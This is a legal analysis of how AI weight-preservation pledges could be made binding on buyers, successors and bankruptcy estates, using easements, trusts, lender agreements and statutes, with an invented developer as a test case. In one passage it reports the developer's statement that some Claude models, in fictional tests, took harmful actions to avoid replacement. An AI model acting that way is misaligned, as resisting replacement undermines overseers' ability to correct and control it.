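# Making AI weight-preservation pledges binding on successors, buyers and bankruptcy estates

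## The pledges to keep retired models, and the events that end them

A preservation pledge is an AI developer's public promise to keep the weights of models it has retired. Weights are the numbers, stored as files, that training produces and that define the model. The best-known pledge, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), lasts as long as the company exists. But companies change hands, merge and fail, and the successor, meaning whoever holds the weights afterwards, has promised nothing. Easements, trusts, deposits with archives, corporate charters and, as a last resort, statutes are long-established ways to make a duty outlast the person who took it on. Whether any of them works for a set of files depends on property law, bankruptcy law and who pays.

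### Why deletion is final

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training begins with random weights. The developer's software compares the model's predictions with real text, slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. The result is a very large file of weights. To run the model, the developer loads this file onto suitable processors, together with the code that describes the layers. Since the file is useless without that code, the essay *Model weight preservation* uses its title phrase as shorthand for keeping the architecture and the running code too, and a sensible reader would interpret a pledge the same way.

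A developer that deletes its last copy of a model cannot recover it by training again. The final weights depend on the random starting point, the order of the data and the rounding errors of thousands of processors working in parallel, so a second run produces a different model. Even producing a similar model requires the original data, settings and code. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reproducing AI systems to this combination of nondeterministic models and the data, configurations and policies around them.

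Storing a model's weights costs little. *Model weight preservation* reports estimates from three chatbots, each under $100 a year for one copy. Keeping a model in service is expensive because every model on offer ties up hardware. Anthropic says this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, and gives it as the reason for retiring any of them. A developer that retires a model therefore stops answering requests to it but can keep the files.

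### What the developers have promised

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of its models "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The pledge covers every model the company has released to the public and any it puts to "significant internal use" from then on. Anthropic will also keep a report on each retired model, along with the record of an interview with the model about its development and preferences. The pledge contains no exceptions and no provision for a buyer, a merger or a bankruptcy. Anthropic calls it a "small and low-cost first step".

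Anthropic gives four reasons. First, in fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse, and the company hopes that retiring models more gently will make this less likely. Second, some users value a particular model. Third, researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Fourth, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, though the company calls this the most speculative reason.

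One can reject the last reason and still want the files kept. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who cannot take model welfare seriously but is wholly in favour of archiving weights. *Model weight preservation* treats welfare as a serious concern but questions whether storing one copy helps any being to survive, much as storing a person's DNA would not keep that person alive. It supports the pledge mainly as a precedent against irreversible acts. The case for preservation is thus broader than the case for model welfare. This breadth will matter when a court or a charity regulator asks what public purpose the files serve.

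In January 2026 Anthropic restated the pledge in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. This version makes an exception for "extreme cases, such as if we were legally required to delete these weights". The words "such as" allow for cases other than deletion orders. One possible case comes from Haggstrom, who imagines in *On model weight preservation* that a model already in use turns out to be dangerously good at, say, designing biological weapons. A stored copy could then be stolen, and Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break its pledge in that event and, since the event is plausible, should not have made it. An exception for extreme cases partly meets this objection, but it lets the company decide what is extreme.

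Askell and colleagues also go further than the pledge did. They write that if Anthropic ceases to exist, the company will "try to find a way to preserve these weights". This promise commits only to an effort, names no recipient and sets aside no money. It also appears in a document that Anthropic wrote mainly for Claude and expects to change in important ways.

Anthropic had not changed the November wording by August 2026, and in late November *Model deprecations*, its running list for developers, still referred to a commitment to long-term preservation. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, and the list shows six more retirements between February and August. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use Opus 3, and developers can request access. The company declined to promise the same for every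 later model.

Other developers have said less. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a farewell post, which TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* dates to 1 May. "We will proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive," he told the model, for historians to have one day. He was referring only to GPT-4 and didn't say how long OpenAI would keep the weights. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software projects cope with retirements, compares three companies' policies and reports a commitment to preserve weights only for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it lists notice periods ranging from six months for generally available models to two weeks for some previews. For Google, it lists earliest shutdown dates and a similar minimum notice period for previews. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks the company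 to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights.

### A promise that nobody paid for

If Anthropic or a similar company abandoned its preservation pledge, the public ordinarily could not enforce it as a contract. Common-law courts usually require consideration, meaning something given in return for the promise, and the public gave nothing for this pledge. A paying customer has a slightly stronger case but would have to show that the pledge was part of the bargain, and standard terms of service usually provide that the written terms are the whole agreement.

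A second route is promissory estoppel. A court may enforce a promise given for nothing in return if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did rely on it and was harmed as a result, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. Anthropic promised to keep the files but did not promise anyone the use of them, so it is hard to see who could reasonably have built a business or research programme on the pledge. A researcher who put off an experiment because the model would always exist somewhere has a weak case. Even a claimant who wins may get only money for wasted expense, without an order to keep the files. The model itself, whose welfare is one of the stated reasons for the pledge, cannot sue because it is not a legal person.

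So the pledge rests on the company's good faith and its concern for its reputation. These offer some protection while the people who made the promise remain in charge, but the industry's record on voluntary promises is discouraging even when companies keep the same owners. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful.

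Even an enforceable contract would bind the parties who made it, not a stranger who later buys the weights. Whether a duty can pass to that buyer depends on what kind of property the weights are.

### Trade secrets in a file

Copyright is a doubtful basis for owning weights. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that weights fall outside the part of copyright that covers derivative works because they are functional and express nothing. The US Copyright Office also refuses protection to material that a machine generated without enough human authorship, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) extends this reasoning to weights because they come out of a "highly stochastic and semi-automated" process. The European discussion is slightly more favorable to copyright. *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024), on Kluwer Copyright Blog, accepts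 that high-level control over training might be enough to make someone the author, but treats the functional character of weights as a harder obstacle. European law also gives the makers of databases a separate right, but the United States has no such right for American developers to rely on, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

That leaves trade secret law and contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep from them. Weights behind a company's firewall fit that description reasonably well, although The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* describes even trade secret law as a struggling fit and contract drafting as the last real defence. McCabe observes that developers have kept exclusive control despite the uncertainty. Relying on trade secrecy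 creates two problems for preservation. First, trade secrets have no public register where a buyer can look up restrictions, as there is for land and, in similar form, for patents and copyrights. Second, a secret loses value as more people hold it, so its owner always has a reason to limit the number of copies.

It helps preservation a good deal, however, that anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them without loss, and that the copy is the same model in every respect. Unlike the owner of a historic house, the owner of a model can give a museum a copy in an afternoon and keep using the original.

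### Harrow

Harrow, an invented AI developer under US law, will serve as a test case for the legal devices. It has ten retired models, each with one trillion parameters (the individual weights). At two bytes per parameter, each model takes up 2 terabytes, and all ten take up 20 terabytes, which would fit on one of the larger hard drives now on sale. Harrow has made the same pledge as Anthropic, to preserve its models' weights for the lifetime of the company. It has also borrowed $3 billion, secured by all its assets, including the retired models. If Harrow defaults, the lender may have those assets sold and take the proceeds ahead of other creditors. A prospective buyer wants only the newest model, which is still in service.

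### Five ways to change hands

The buyer might start with a **share purchase**. Harrow remains the same legal entity, so it still owns the weights and owes the loan, and the lifetime named in the pledge continues. But the new shareholders choose the board, and a board can withdraw an unenforceable pledge at its first meeting. A company can guard against this in its constitution. Anthropic has partly done so with a class of shares that elects directors and is held by a trust.

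In a **merger**, two companies become one. The survivor takes over the property and debts of the company that disappears, without having to transfer them item by item, so it would also take over an enforceable duty to keep weights. A bare pledge to keep them for Harrow's lifetime would expire if Harrow were the company that disappeared. Deal lawyers often use another form of merger, in which the buyer sets up an empty subsidiary that merges into Harrow, and Harrow survives as a company the buyer owns. The pledge would then still be running. Lawyers choose between the two forms for tax reasons or to avoid disturbing valuable licences, probably without considering retired models.

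An **asset sale** suits Harrow's buyer best, because the buyer can choose which assets to take and isn't bound by Harrow's promises unless it agrees to take them on. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the buyer is really the seller under a new name, but these are unlikely to apply to an independent company that pays a fair price. The ten old models may stay with Harrow, which still has its pledge but no longer has a product. Or the buyer may ask for them too, to keep them from competitors, since old weights can reveal a good deal about how Harrow built its new models. The buyer can then delete them without breaking any promise of its own.

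The last two events occur in bankruptcy. When a US company files, its property passes into a bankruptcy estate, the pool from which its creditors are paid. Section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code defines the estate broadly as the debtor's legal and equitable interests in property at the start of the case, including intangible property such as trade secrets. But the estate cannot hold more than the debtor held before, as the Supreme Court stated in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology*. The estate therefore takes Harrow's weights subject to any valid restriction already on Harrow's ownership, but it is not restricted by intentions that Harrow merely announced.

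**Chapter 11** of the Code is for reorganisation. Harrow would go on trading, normally under its existing managers, while it negotiated a plan for paying its creditors some part of what it owes. The managers would have to answer to those creditors for their spending. If Harrow had signed a paid contract to preserve the weights, it could ask the court to approve rejection, which would let it stop performing and leave the other side with a claim for money. It would not need to reject a mere pledge. If the plan succeeds, the same company emerges, often with its former lenders as shareholders, and keeping the pledge would depend on their goodwill. Many debtors instead sell their main business during the case. Harrow's buyer would also like this, because a court can approve a free-and-clear sale, which removes other people's interests in the property sold.

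Even then, the buyer may get less than a working business. A developer often holds its training data and software tools under licence, and the holder of a non-exclusive licence generally cannot transfer it without the licensor's consent. The buyer could therefore own the weights but have no right to retrain them with the original data. This lowers the price of any model, including a retired one that would already have sold for little.

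In a **Chapter 7** liquidation, a trustee takes over, sells what it can and distributes the money. If the newest model sells for less than $3 billion, Harrow's lender has a claim on nearly all of it, and the trustee should not spend the little that remains on an archive. The trustee may abandon property that is worth nothing to the creditors, which returns it to the company. By then Harrow has no staff or income, so its cloud storage bill goes unpaid, and after some months the provider deletes the files under its ordinary terms. Liquidation does not in itself dissolve a company, so Harrow may still be on the state's register when the files are deleted, and its pledge to keep them for the company's lifetime would technically still be running.

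### Binding the owner, or placing a copy

There are two ways to prevent this. One is to bind whoever owns the weights, so that the duty to keep them passes from Harrow to its buyer and then to any later buyer. The other is to place a copy with someone else before anything goes wrong and let the owner do as it likes with the original. Mowshowitz had the second in mind when he remarked that Anthropic could practicably arrange for others to take over the burden if the company ceased to exist.

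Binding the owner keeps the secret weights in one place, which owners and lenders will prefer, and requires nothing of outsiders except that someone be entitled to enforce the duty. But the legal requirements are demanding, since a court must be willing to hold a new owner to a promise it never made, and a bankruptcy court must be unwilling to wipe the promise out. This approach also works only if a successor takes the models. Harrow's buyer does not want the ten old models, and will want them less if they come with a perpetual duty of care. The duty will then stay with Harrow, which can no longer perform it.

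A copy held elsewhere would survive most of these events. If the buyer or the cloud provider deletes Harrow's files, the models still exist. But each further copy must be guarded against theft, and a careless deposit could destroy the secrecy on which the owner's property and the lender's security depend. Somebody also has to pay the new holder. Once Harrow has filed for bankruptcy, its managers can no longer give away its property as they please. If they hand over the copies shortly before filing, when the company is already insolvent, the creditors may ask a court to undo the transfer.

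## Attaching the duty to the weights, as preservation easements do for buildings

Harrow cannot know who will own its weights in twenty years. With ordinary contracts, Harrow must get its buyer to promise to keep the weights, that buyer must get the same promise from the next, and if one seller carelessly omits it, later owners are not bound. A duty attached to the weights would bind a lender that forecloses, a buyer in a liquidation or a company that does not exist yet, whether or not any of them cares about old models. This would not be unfair to them, provided that each could find out about the duty before paying and lower its offer to match.

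Such a duty would also burden the owner of the weights less than a similar duty burdens the owner of a historic house. A valuable plot may be worth more with the house demolished, and an owner who promises to keep the house gives up that gain. The owner of old weights rarely gains much by deleting them. Under the duty, it could still run the models, train new ones from copies and keep the files secret. It would give up a small saving on storage and, more seriously, the option of deleting the files to keep them from thieves and rivals.

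### How an easement on a building works

American law already uses servitudes to attach duties to land and buildings. *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008) describes a servitude as an interest that lets its holder use someone else's property in a specified way, object to specified uses of it, or insist on specified behaviour. The burden passes automatically to later owners. A conservation easement is a servitude that protects land or resources, and a preservation easement is the version for historic places. *Servitudes Done "Proper"ly* (Elia) gives an estimate of about 191,000 conservation easements in the United States, covering nearly 33 million acres.

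The owner first chooses a holder for the easement. According to the National Trust for Historic Preservation's *Preservation Easements*, the holder is either a public body or a non-profit organisation with a preservation or conservation mission, and most owners donate the easement. The easement document lists the features the owner must keep, the works it forbids, the works that need the holder's approval and the maintenance the owner must carry out. Photographs and floor plans, known as baseline documentation, record the building's condition on the day of the grant to prevent later disputes. Most holders also ask for a one-off payment towards monitoring and possible lawsuits.

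The parties then record the easement in the public land records. Under a Michigan statute reproduced by the Farmland Information Center (2019), an unrecorded preservation easement has no effect against a buyer who pays in good faith without actually knowing of it. Once the easement is recorded, any competent lawyer for the buyer will find it. The Maryland Historical Trust's *Preservation Easements* describes easements as "tied to the property, not the property owner", so the buyer is bound without signing anything.

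After that, the holder has to monitor the property. Under Prince George's County Planning Department's *Preservation Easement Program* (2023), staff visit each property once a year for an hour or two, examine the protected features, ask about planned work and send the owner a written report. If an owner breaks the terms, the holder can sue. Maine's statute, *Preservation Interest* (Maine Legislature, 2023), lets the holder enter at reasonable times and allows enforcement by injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An injunction is more useful here than damages because money cannot bring back a demolished house.

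The same Maine statute weakens the case for easements somewhat, because it lets the holder release its interest, in whole or in part, for whatever payment it thinks fit, subject to the terms of the original agreement. Prince George's County Planning Department also warns that a successful programme needs a holder with the resources and the will to enforce. An easement therefore requires trust in the holder instead of in the later owners. That is still a large improvement, since Harrow can choose the holder in advance but can't choose every later owner.

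### What the 1981 Act changed

For centuries judges disliked restrictions that outlived the people who agreed to them. Elia lists several obstacles that the common law, which judges make case by case, placed on such restrictions. Courts traditionally recognised only four negative easements, which are rights to stop an owner from doing something on the owner's own land. These protected light, air, the physical support of neighbouring land and the flow of artificial streams. A right to stop demolition was not among them. If the benefit of an easement belonged to a person or organisation rather than to a neighbouring plot, the holder could not transfer it.

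A covenant, which is a promise about land, could generally bind later owners at law only if it arose between landlord and tenant or between seller and buyer. It also had to "touch or concern" the land on both sides. A charity that simply signed a document with a homeowner was neither landlord nor seller, and it often owned no nearby land for the promise to benefit. A permanent restriction also risked being void as an unreasonable restraint on resale.

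The Uniform Conservation Easement Act (1981), a model law for states to adopt, removed most of these obstacles. Under the Act, an easement is valid even if the holder owns no neighbouring land, and the holder can transfer it to another qualified holder. The easement can impose positive duties, such as repairs, as well as prohibitions. The parties can also give a charity or public body other than the holder the right to enforce it. By Elia's count, 25 states have adopted the Act, many others have copied parts of it, and all fifty have some statute that validates these easements.

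Elia finds it somewhat surprising that so few people had challenged conservation easements in court before the Act. The legislatures were mainly removing doubt about whether the easements would hold. Owners wanted that assurance because they were giving up valuable rights, often in return for a tax deduction. Harrow, its lender and any charity that agreed to act as holder would want the same assurance.

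They cannot get it from the 1981 Act, which defines a conservation easement as "a nonpossessory interest of a holder in real property", meaning a right over land, or something fixed to it, that the holder does not occupy. A model's weights are not land or fixed to it. Maine's statute lets a holder forbid the removal of artefacts, including tools and bottles, from a historic site. If Harrow granted a similar easement over the building where its drives stand, the building would need some historical interest of its own, and the duty would stay with the building when Harrow sold the weights.

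### Ships, machines and collections

The United States protects some movable property by covenant. The National Park Service's *Easements, Covenants and Memorandums of Agreement* describes federal maritime heritage grants, which require a covenant for a restored ship if the grant exceeds $50,000. The covenant lasts at least ten years, rising to 25 for grants above $750,000, and the recipient must register it with the ship's title. The Park Service's flowchart for the programme, *Which Type of Protection is Right for You?*, recommends covenants for personal property, which it defines to include any "moveable or intangible item" that a person can own. That definition would cover weights. But the duty arises as a condition of the grant, and registration gives a later buyer notice of the covenant without settling whether it binds that buyer. Weights, unlike ships, also have no title with which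 to register a covenant.

France has gone much further. Its Heritage Code lets the state classify movable objects of public interest for history, art, science or technology, and the Ministère de la Culture's *Aide-mémoire sur la législation des monuments historiques* sets out what this means for private owners. An owner needs permission to alter a classified object, and nobody may break up a classified collection without permission. A seller must tell the buyer about the classification and notify the ministry within fifteen days. Anyone responsible for a protected object who lets it be destroyed through gross negligence faces up to six months in prison and a fine of €7,500. Classification normally requires a private owner's consent, though the government can impose it by decree and may then have to pay compensation.

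In a 2019 guide to scientific and industrial objects, the Ministère de la Culture adds that the effects of classification follow the object, whoever comes to hold it, and that officials check each object at least every five years. This is very nearly the duty Harrow needs, and it shows that a legislature can attach such a duty to movable property. In its summary, the ministry treats the regime as an exception to the Civil Code's basic rule that movables pass freely from hand to hand, which suggests why it required a statute.

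Even the French law would fit weights badly. The 2019 guide equates movable objects with bodies that can travel from one place to another. A hard drive is such a body, but a set of numbers probably is not. If the state classified one of Harrow's drives, the owner would have to look after that particular drive, which will eventually fail. Files survive because someone keeps copying them to new hardware, so a law for weights would have to protect the numbers and let owners discard the drives.

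### Why the lender comes first

Even a valid easement can be lost if the owner mortgaged the property before granting it. WeConservePA's *Pre-Existing Mortgages in Easement Transactions* explains that competing interests in land rank "first in time, first in right". If the owner stops paying the earlier mortgage, the lender can force a public sale, and the buyer takes the property free of the easement. Had the owner granted the easement first, the lender could sell the property only subject to it. The 1981 Act follows the same rule and does not impair interests that existed before the easement unless their owners consent.

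*Mitchell v. Commissioner*, published as Tax Notes' *Subordination Requirement for Charitable Deduction Wasn't Met* (2015), suggests that even a solvent owner may need existing lenders to agree to rank behind an easement. In 2003 a family partnership gave a charity an easement over 180 acres of a Colorado ranch. The man who had sold the family the land still held security over it for the unpaid price, and he did not agree to rank behind the easement until 2005. During those two years the partnership paid on time and had enough assets to clear the debt. The federal appeals court still refused a tax deduction for the easement, which the family had valued at $504,000, because tax rules required the lender's agreement at the time of the gift. The court also refused to disregard the risk of foreclosure as too remote.

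Another appeals court reached the same result in *Minnick v. Commissioner* (2015, via Justia), where the easement contained the donors' incorrect assurance about the mortgage. Both are tax cases, but a charity faces the same risk even if tax doesn't concern it. It still needs the lender's signature, even if the developer is financially sound today or says that no lender has a conflicting claim.

WeConservePA describes three agreements a lender may sign. The lender can sign a consent, which confirms that granting the easement does not breach the loan. It can sign a non-disturbance agreement, promising that any forced sale will leave the easement in place. Or it can sign a subordination, which puts its own rights behind the easement holder's in every respect. The wording can be very brief. In a form described by SARE, an American sustainable-farming programme, the lender "hereby subordinates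 the lien" of its mortgage to the easement.

### A weights easement for Harrow

An easement over Harrow's ten retired models might contain these terms:

1. Harrow grants the easement to a named charity, the holder. A schedule identifies each model by its hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file and that changes if even one weight changes.
2. The owner keeps two complete copies of each model at separate sites, with the code needed to run it, and replaces any copy that fails. It may use, license and retrain further copies as it likes.
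3. Once a year the owner proves to the holder that the copies are intact. The holder never receives the weights.
4. The owner sells the models only subject to the easement, shows the buyer its terms and notifies the holder within fifteen days.
5. An owner that no longer wants the models offers them to the holder, or to someone the holder approves, before it stops paying for storage.
6. The owner deletes a model only if the law requires it, or if the holder agrees in writing that keeping the model has become too dangerous.
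7. The holder may seek a court order to keep or restore the files. A second named charity may do so if the holder fails to act, and the holder cannot release the easement without that charity's consent.
8. The parties enter the easement in a public register, which lists each model's name, hash, owner and holder.

The hash identifies the protected weights, much as photographs and floor plans document a protected building. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so the register can be public while the models stay secret.

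The yearly proof needs more than the hash in the register, because an owner could copy that out long after deleting the file. On the day of the grant, the holder's engineer would visit Harrow, generate a few hundred random strings, place each one in front of the model's file, hash the two together and take away the results. Each year the holder would send the owner an unused string, and only someone with the whole file could return the right hash. At a gigabyte a second, the calculation takes about half an hour for one of Harrow's 2-terabyte models. A dishonest owner could still produce the hashes for both copies from a single file, so the holder would need to visit occasionally.

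The fifth term covers a buyer who wants only the newest model. The sixth addresses Haggstrom's objection about models that prove dangerous, and it prevents the company from making the decision alone.

### What Harrow's lender would have to sign

Harrow borrowed its $3 billion before anyone thought of an easement, so the lender's claim would take priority over it. The lender would have to consent to the easement, because a loan secured on all of a company's assets almost certainly forbids new burdens on them. It would also have to sign a non-disturbance agreement for the retired models. Harrow could probably do without full subordination, which WeConservePA says lenders grant less readily. Land donors need subordination mainly to get a tax deduction, which Harrow couldn't claim anyway because the deduction is for easements over real property.

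Lenders consider what their security will be worth once the easement is in place. For land, they typically want that value to exceed the loan by at least 20%, according to WeConservePA. Nearly all the value of Harrow's collateral lies in its newest model, which the easement would not cover. Storing two copies of each of the ten old models would cost less than $2,000 a year, at the estimate of under $100 per copy, though secure storage would cost more. A lender might worry more about no longer being able to promise a buyer the right to destroy files that rivals would like to study.

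The hardest negotiation would be over the newest model, which will eventually be retired too. If the easement covered that model automatically on retirement, the lender would be accepting a future restriction on its main collateral. The lender might agree, since a model has usually lost much of its value by then. If it refused, Harrow would need a new signature from the lender each time it retired a model, perhaps when Harrow was short of money and had little bargaining power.

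Harrow could avoid the request by granting the easement between loans. WeConservePA says that repaying the old mortgage and refinancing afterwards is simpler, though not always practical. If the lender refused and Harrow later defaulted, the charity could still try to buy the models at the forced sale. If this were land, the charity's bid would have to cover the earlier mortgage. For Harrow that would mean $3 billion, unless the lender agreed to sell the ten old models separately.

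### What would need a statute

Harrow and the holder could sign nearly all these terms now as a contract, with the holder promising to carry out the checks in return, and the lender could sign its part too. But the contract could not reliably bind the next owner. Van Houweling notes that the current Restatement, an influential summary of American servitude law, leaves open whether a servitude can attach to anything except land. To be safe, Harrow would need a statute declaring that a weights easement binds later owners even though it involves no land and they never agreed to it. Much of the wording could come from the 1981 Act, with trained models in place of real property.

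The register would take more work, because an entry must count as notice to every buyer and lender. States already run public files in which lenders give notice of their security interests in movable and intangible property, but these are indexed by the borrower's name. Someone buying from Harrow's successor would search under the successor's name and miss an entry filed under Harrow's. A register of weights should therefore be searchable by model and by hash. Even then, a dishonest seller could change one weight to produce a new hash and pass the file off as a different model. The statute would have to specify whether an innocent buyer of that file takes it free of the duty.

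The choice of legislature also matters, because weights are easy to move. Land stays in one county, so its owner cannot escape the local registry, but Harrow could move 20 terabytes to another state in a day or sell them to a company abroad. If only one state legislated, a buyer who disliked the duty could try to hold the weights elsewhere. An act of Congress, or similar statutes in most states, would close this domestic gap. Exports would be harder to detect. France forbids the permanent export of classified objects, and an official can see that a ship has gone, but weights can leave the country while a perfect copy stays behind.

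## Holding the weights in a charitable or purpose trust

A trust avoids the difficulty of binding later owners because Harrow transfers the weights to a trustee, who must use them for the purpose Harrow has written down. Harrow can then no longer sell or delete them. Neither a buyer of Harrow nor its bankruptcy estate would get the weights, although creditors may try to undo a transfer that Harrow made while insolvent. Unlike a weights easement, a trust would not need a new statute, because American courts already enforce trusts over movable and intangible property.

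### Owning property for someone else's purpose

The person who sets up a trust is the settlor. The trustee holds legal title, so it signs the storage contract and can sue a thief, but it may not treat the property as its own. A family trust benefits named people, the beneficiaries, who can sue a careless trustee. A charitable trust has a public purpose instead of beneficiaries, and the state attorney general can enforce it.

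Most states have enacted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that the Kansas Judicial Council has published with its drafters' comments. The Code sets few requirements for creating a trust. Harrow would have to show that it intended to create one. It would also have to put some property into the trust, which need not be worth much, and give the trustee duties to perform. The trust would need either a definite beneficiary or one of the purposes that the Code permits. A spoken trust can be valid, but whoever relies on it must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

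Even with requirements this low, Anthropic's pledge has almost certainly not created a trust. Anthropic promised to keep its files, but it did not declare that it holds them for a purpose other than its own. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a substitute, since that trust elects directors and Anthropic does not describe it as holding weights.

### Harrow as its own trustee

Harrow could quickly create a trust by declaring that it now holds its ten retired models as trustee. The files would stay where they are, so the declaration would not endanger their secrecy. A new board could vote to cancel a pledge, but not a trust that the declaration had made irrevocable.

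The weakness is that outsiders would see no change. The Code's drafters advise a settlor who acts as trustee to re-register each asset in its name as trustee, because merely listing the assets can make it hard to confirm title later with people who receive the property. Houses and shares can be re-registered this way, but weights have no register. A buyer who paid a fair price for Harrow's files without hearing of the trust would probably own them free of the trust.

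Whoever controls Harrow would also control the trustee. After a share purchase, the buyer's appointees would look after models they might prefer to delete. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the trustee of the models would be a company with no staff or money. A court could appoint a replacement, but someone would have to ask for one before the cloud provider deleted the files.

### What an independent trustee would receive

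Harrow can avoid most of these problems by transferring property to a trustee it doesn't control, such as a trust company or a university. It must then decide what to transfer.

Harrow could hand over every copy to the trustee. A later owner would then have nothing to delete. But Harrow would need the trustee's permission to compare its old models with new ones or reuse them in training. The models would also be less safe, because one fire or one careless trustee could destroy them all.

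A **second copy with limited rights of use** costs much less. Harrow keeps its originals and all rights in them. The trustee owns the drives that hold the copy and receives a permanent, paid-up licence to copy the files to new drives and run the models for stated purposes. Without the licence, the trustee might have no right to copy the secret information when a drive wears out. Harrow should grant the whole licence on the first day and leave itself no further duties, because a bankrupt company can stop performing a contract. Harrow would pay for storage and the trustee's fees and accept a greater risk of theft. It would also give up the power to destroy every copy of an old model, which some buyers would pay for.

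Harrow could also transfer **the intellectual property** and take back a licence for its own use. The trustee could then charge others for access, and no later owner of Harrow could easily dispute the trustee's right to run the models. But the newest model's value depends partly on trade secrets in the old ones, so Harrow's lender would be unlikely to agree. The trustee can preserve the models without owning those secrets.

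Harrow will also retire more models. Under the Code, a trust can consist of an enforceable promise made to the trustee, so Harrow could promise to deliver a copy of each model on the day it retires the model. In bankruptcy, that promise might give the trust only a claim for money. Harrow would do better to deliver an encrypted copy of each model when it releases the model, if the lender allows it.

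### Whether preserving weights is charitable

Charitable status would let the trust last indefinitely and give the attorney general a role in overseeing it. Section 405 of the Code recognises the relief of poverty, the advancement of education or religion, the promotion of health, governmental purposes, and other purposes that benefit the community. These categories derive from an English statute of 1601. The drafters kept the general community-benefit category because it had proved "remarkably adaptable over the centuries". The Delaware Code expressly includes scientific and literary purposes.

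Education and science are the strongest grounds. A historian in 2060 might want to know how early chatbots answered medical questions, or whether they showed some form of deception before anyone noticed. Published test results can't settle questions that nobody thought to ask at the time, but historians might be able to settle them by studying the models. Heritage is also a good ground, since charities already hold easements over historic houses. A court may doubt that a two-year-old model is historic, but the files may be gone if Harrow waits until historians agree that it is.

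Secrecy could defeat all three grounds. Files that nobody may use don't educate anyone, and a court could reasonably conclude that the trust is Harrow's private backup. The trust therefore needs to offer real access. Researchers could question the models and measure their internal activity on the trustee's machines without taking the files away. Harrow should not have a veto over who gets access, because it could exclude its critics. The trustee would have to rent suitable processors for these sessions, which would cost much more than storing the files.

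The models' own welfare is untested as a charitable purpose, and the nearest precedent is animals. A society that protects animals in general is ordinarily a charity, but a trust for one person's dog is not. Trusts for particular animals needed their own provision, section 408 of the Code. A trust for ten named models looks more like a trust for particular animals, so it may not qualify as charitable.

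Section 408 would not cover the models as it stands. It applies to an animal alive during the settlor's lifetime, and the trust ends when the last such animal dies. A trust under the Delaware Code's equivalent, *Trust for care of an animal* (2006), also ends with the last animal. These limits do not fit a company's stored models, because a company has no lifetime in this sense and a stored model does not die of old age. But section 408 shows how the law can protect something that cannot sue. The settlor or a court can appoint someone to enforce the trust, and anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare may ask the court to do so. Legislatures enacted it without first having to settle what people owe to animals.

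Harrow can avoid the argument about welfare by making education and science the trust's purposes and putting its other aims in a letter of wishes. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* define this as a separate document that records the settlor's intentions without forming part of the trust's terms. If Harrow interviews its models before retiring them, as Anthropic does, it could include any preferences they expressed in the letter.

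A legislature could remove the remaining doubt with one sentence. New York's Estates, Powers & Trusts Law, in the section *Trusts for cemetery purposes*, treats a trust for the perpetual care of graves as charitable and exempts it from the usual limits on duration. A similar sentence about retired models would be a far smaller reform than creating a new kind of servitude and a register for it.

### Purpose trusts, if it is not

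At common law, a trust for a purpose that was not charitable generally failed because nobody had the right to enforce it. Section 409 of the Code lets the settlor give someone that right, usually called an enforcer, but limits enforcement to 21 years. The drafters bracketed the number so that states could choose another. Vermont's statute, *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, still uses 21 years in the version current through the 2026 session. A trust that Harrow created there in December 2026 would be enforceable until December 2047.

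It matters more where the weights go when the trust ends. Under the Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, remaining property goes where the trust document directs or, if it gives no direction, to a living settlor. Harrow should therefore name a museum or another charity to receive the weights. Otherwise, they might return to Harrow after it has a new owner who wants to get rid of them.

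The time limit has also caused trouble outside AI. Some owners put their companies into purpose trusts so that decision-makers do not profit directly from higher earnings. The Oregon State Bar (2025) explains that the restrictions in section 409 are a problem for such trusts, and Oregon passed a statute for these trusts in 2019.

Delaware law suits Harrow better. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, approved in August 2025, revised a section that validates a trust for any declared purpose "that is not impossible of attainment", charitable or not. The section sets no time limit. The trust document can name the enforcer and give that person the exclusive right to sue. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. A Delaware court that refused to call Harrow's trust charitable could therefore still uphold it as a purpose trust, though charitable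 status would affect tax and the attorney general's role.

Delaware law also allows the settlor, the trustee, the other people with duties under the trust and any beneficiaries to rewrite the trust by agreement, and even to change its purpose, unless the trust document expressly rules this out. A purpose trust usually has no beneficiaries, so the enforcers must agree instead. A buyer who acquired Harrow's shares would control the settlor and would need to persuade only the trustee and the enforcers. Harrow can prevent this by including one sentence in the document that prohibits such changes.

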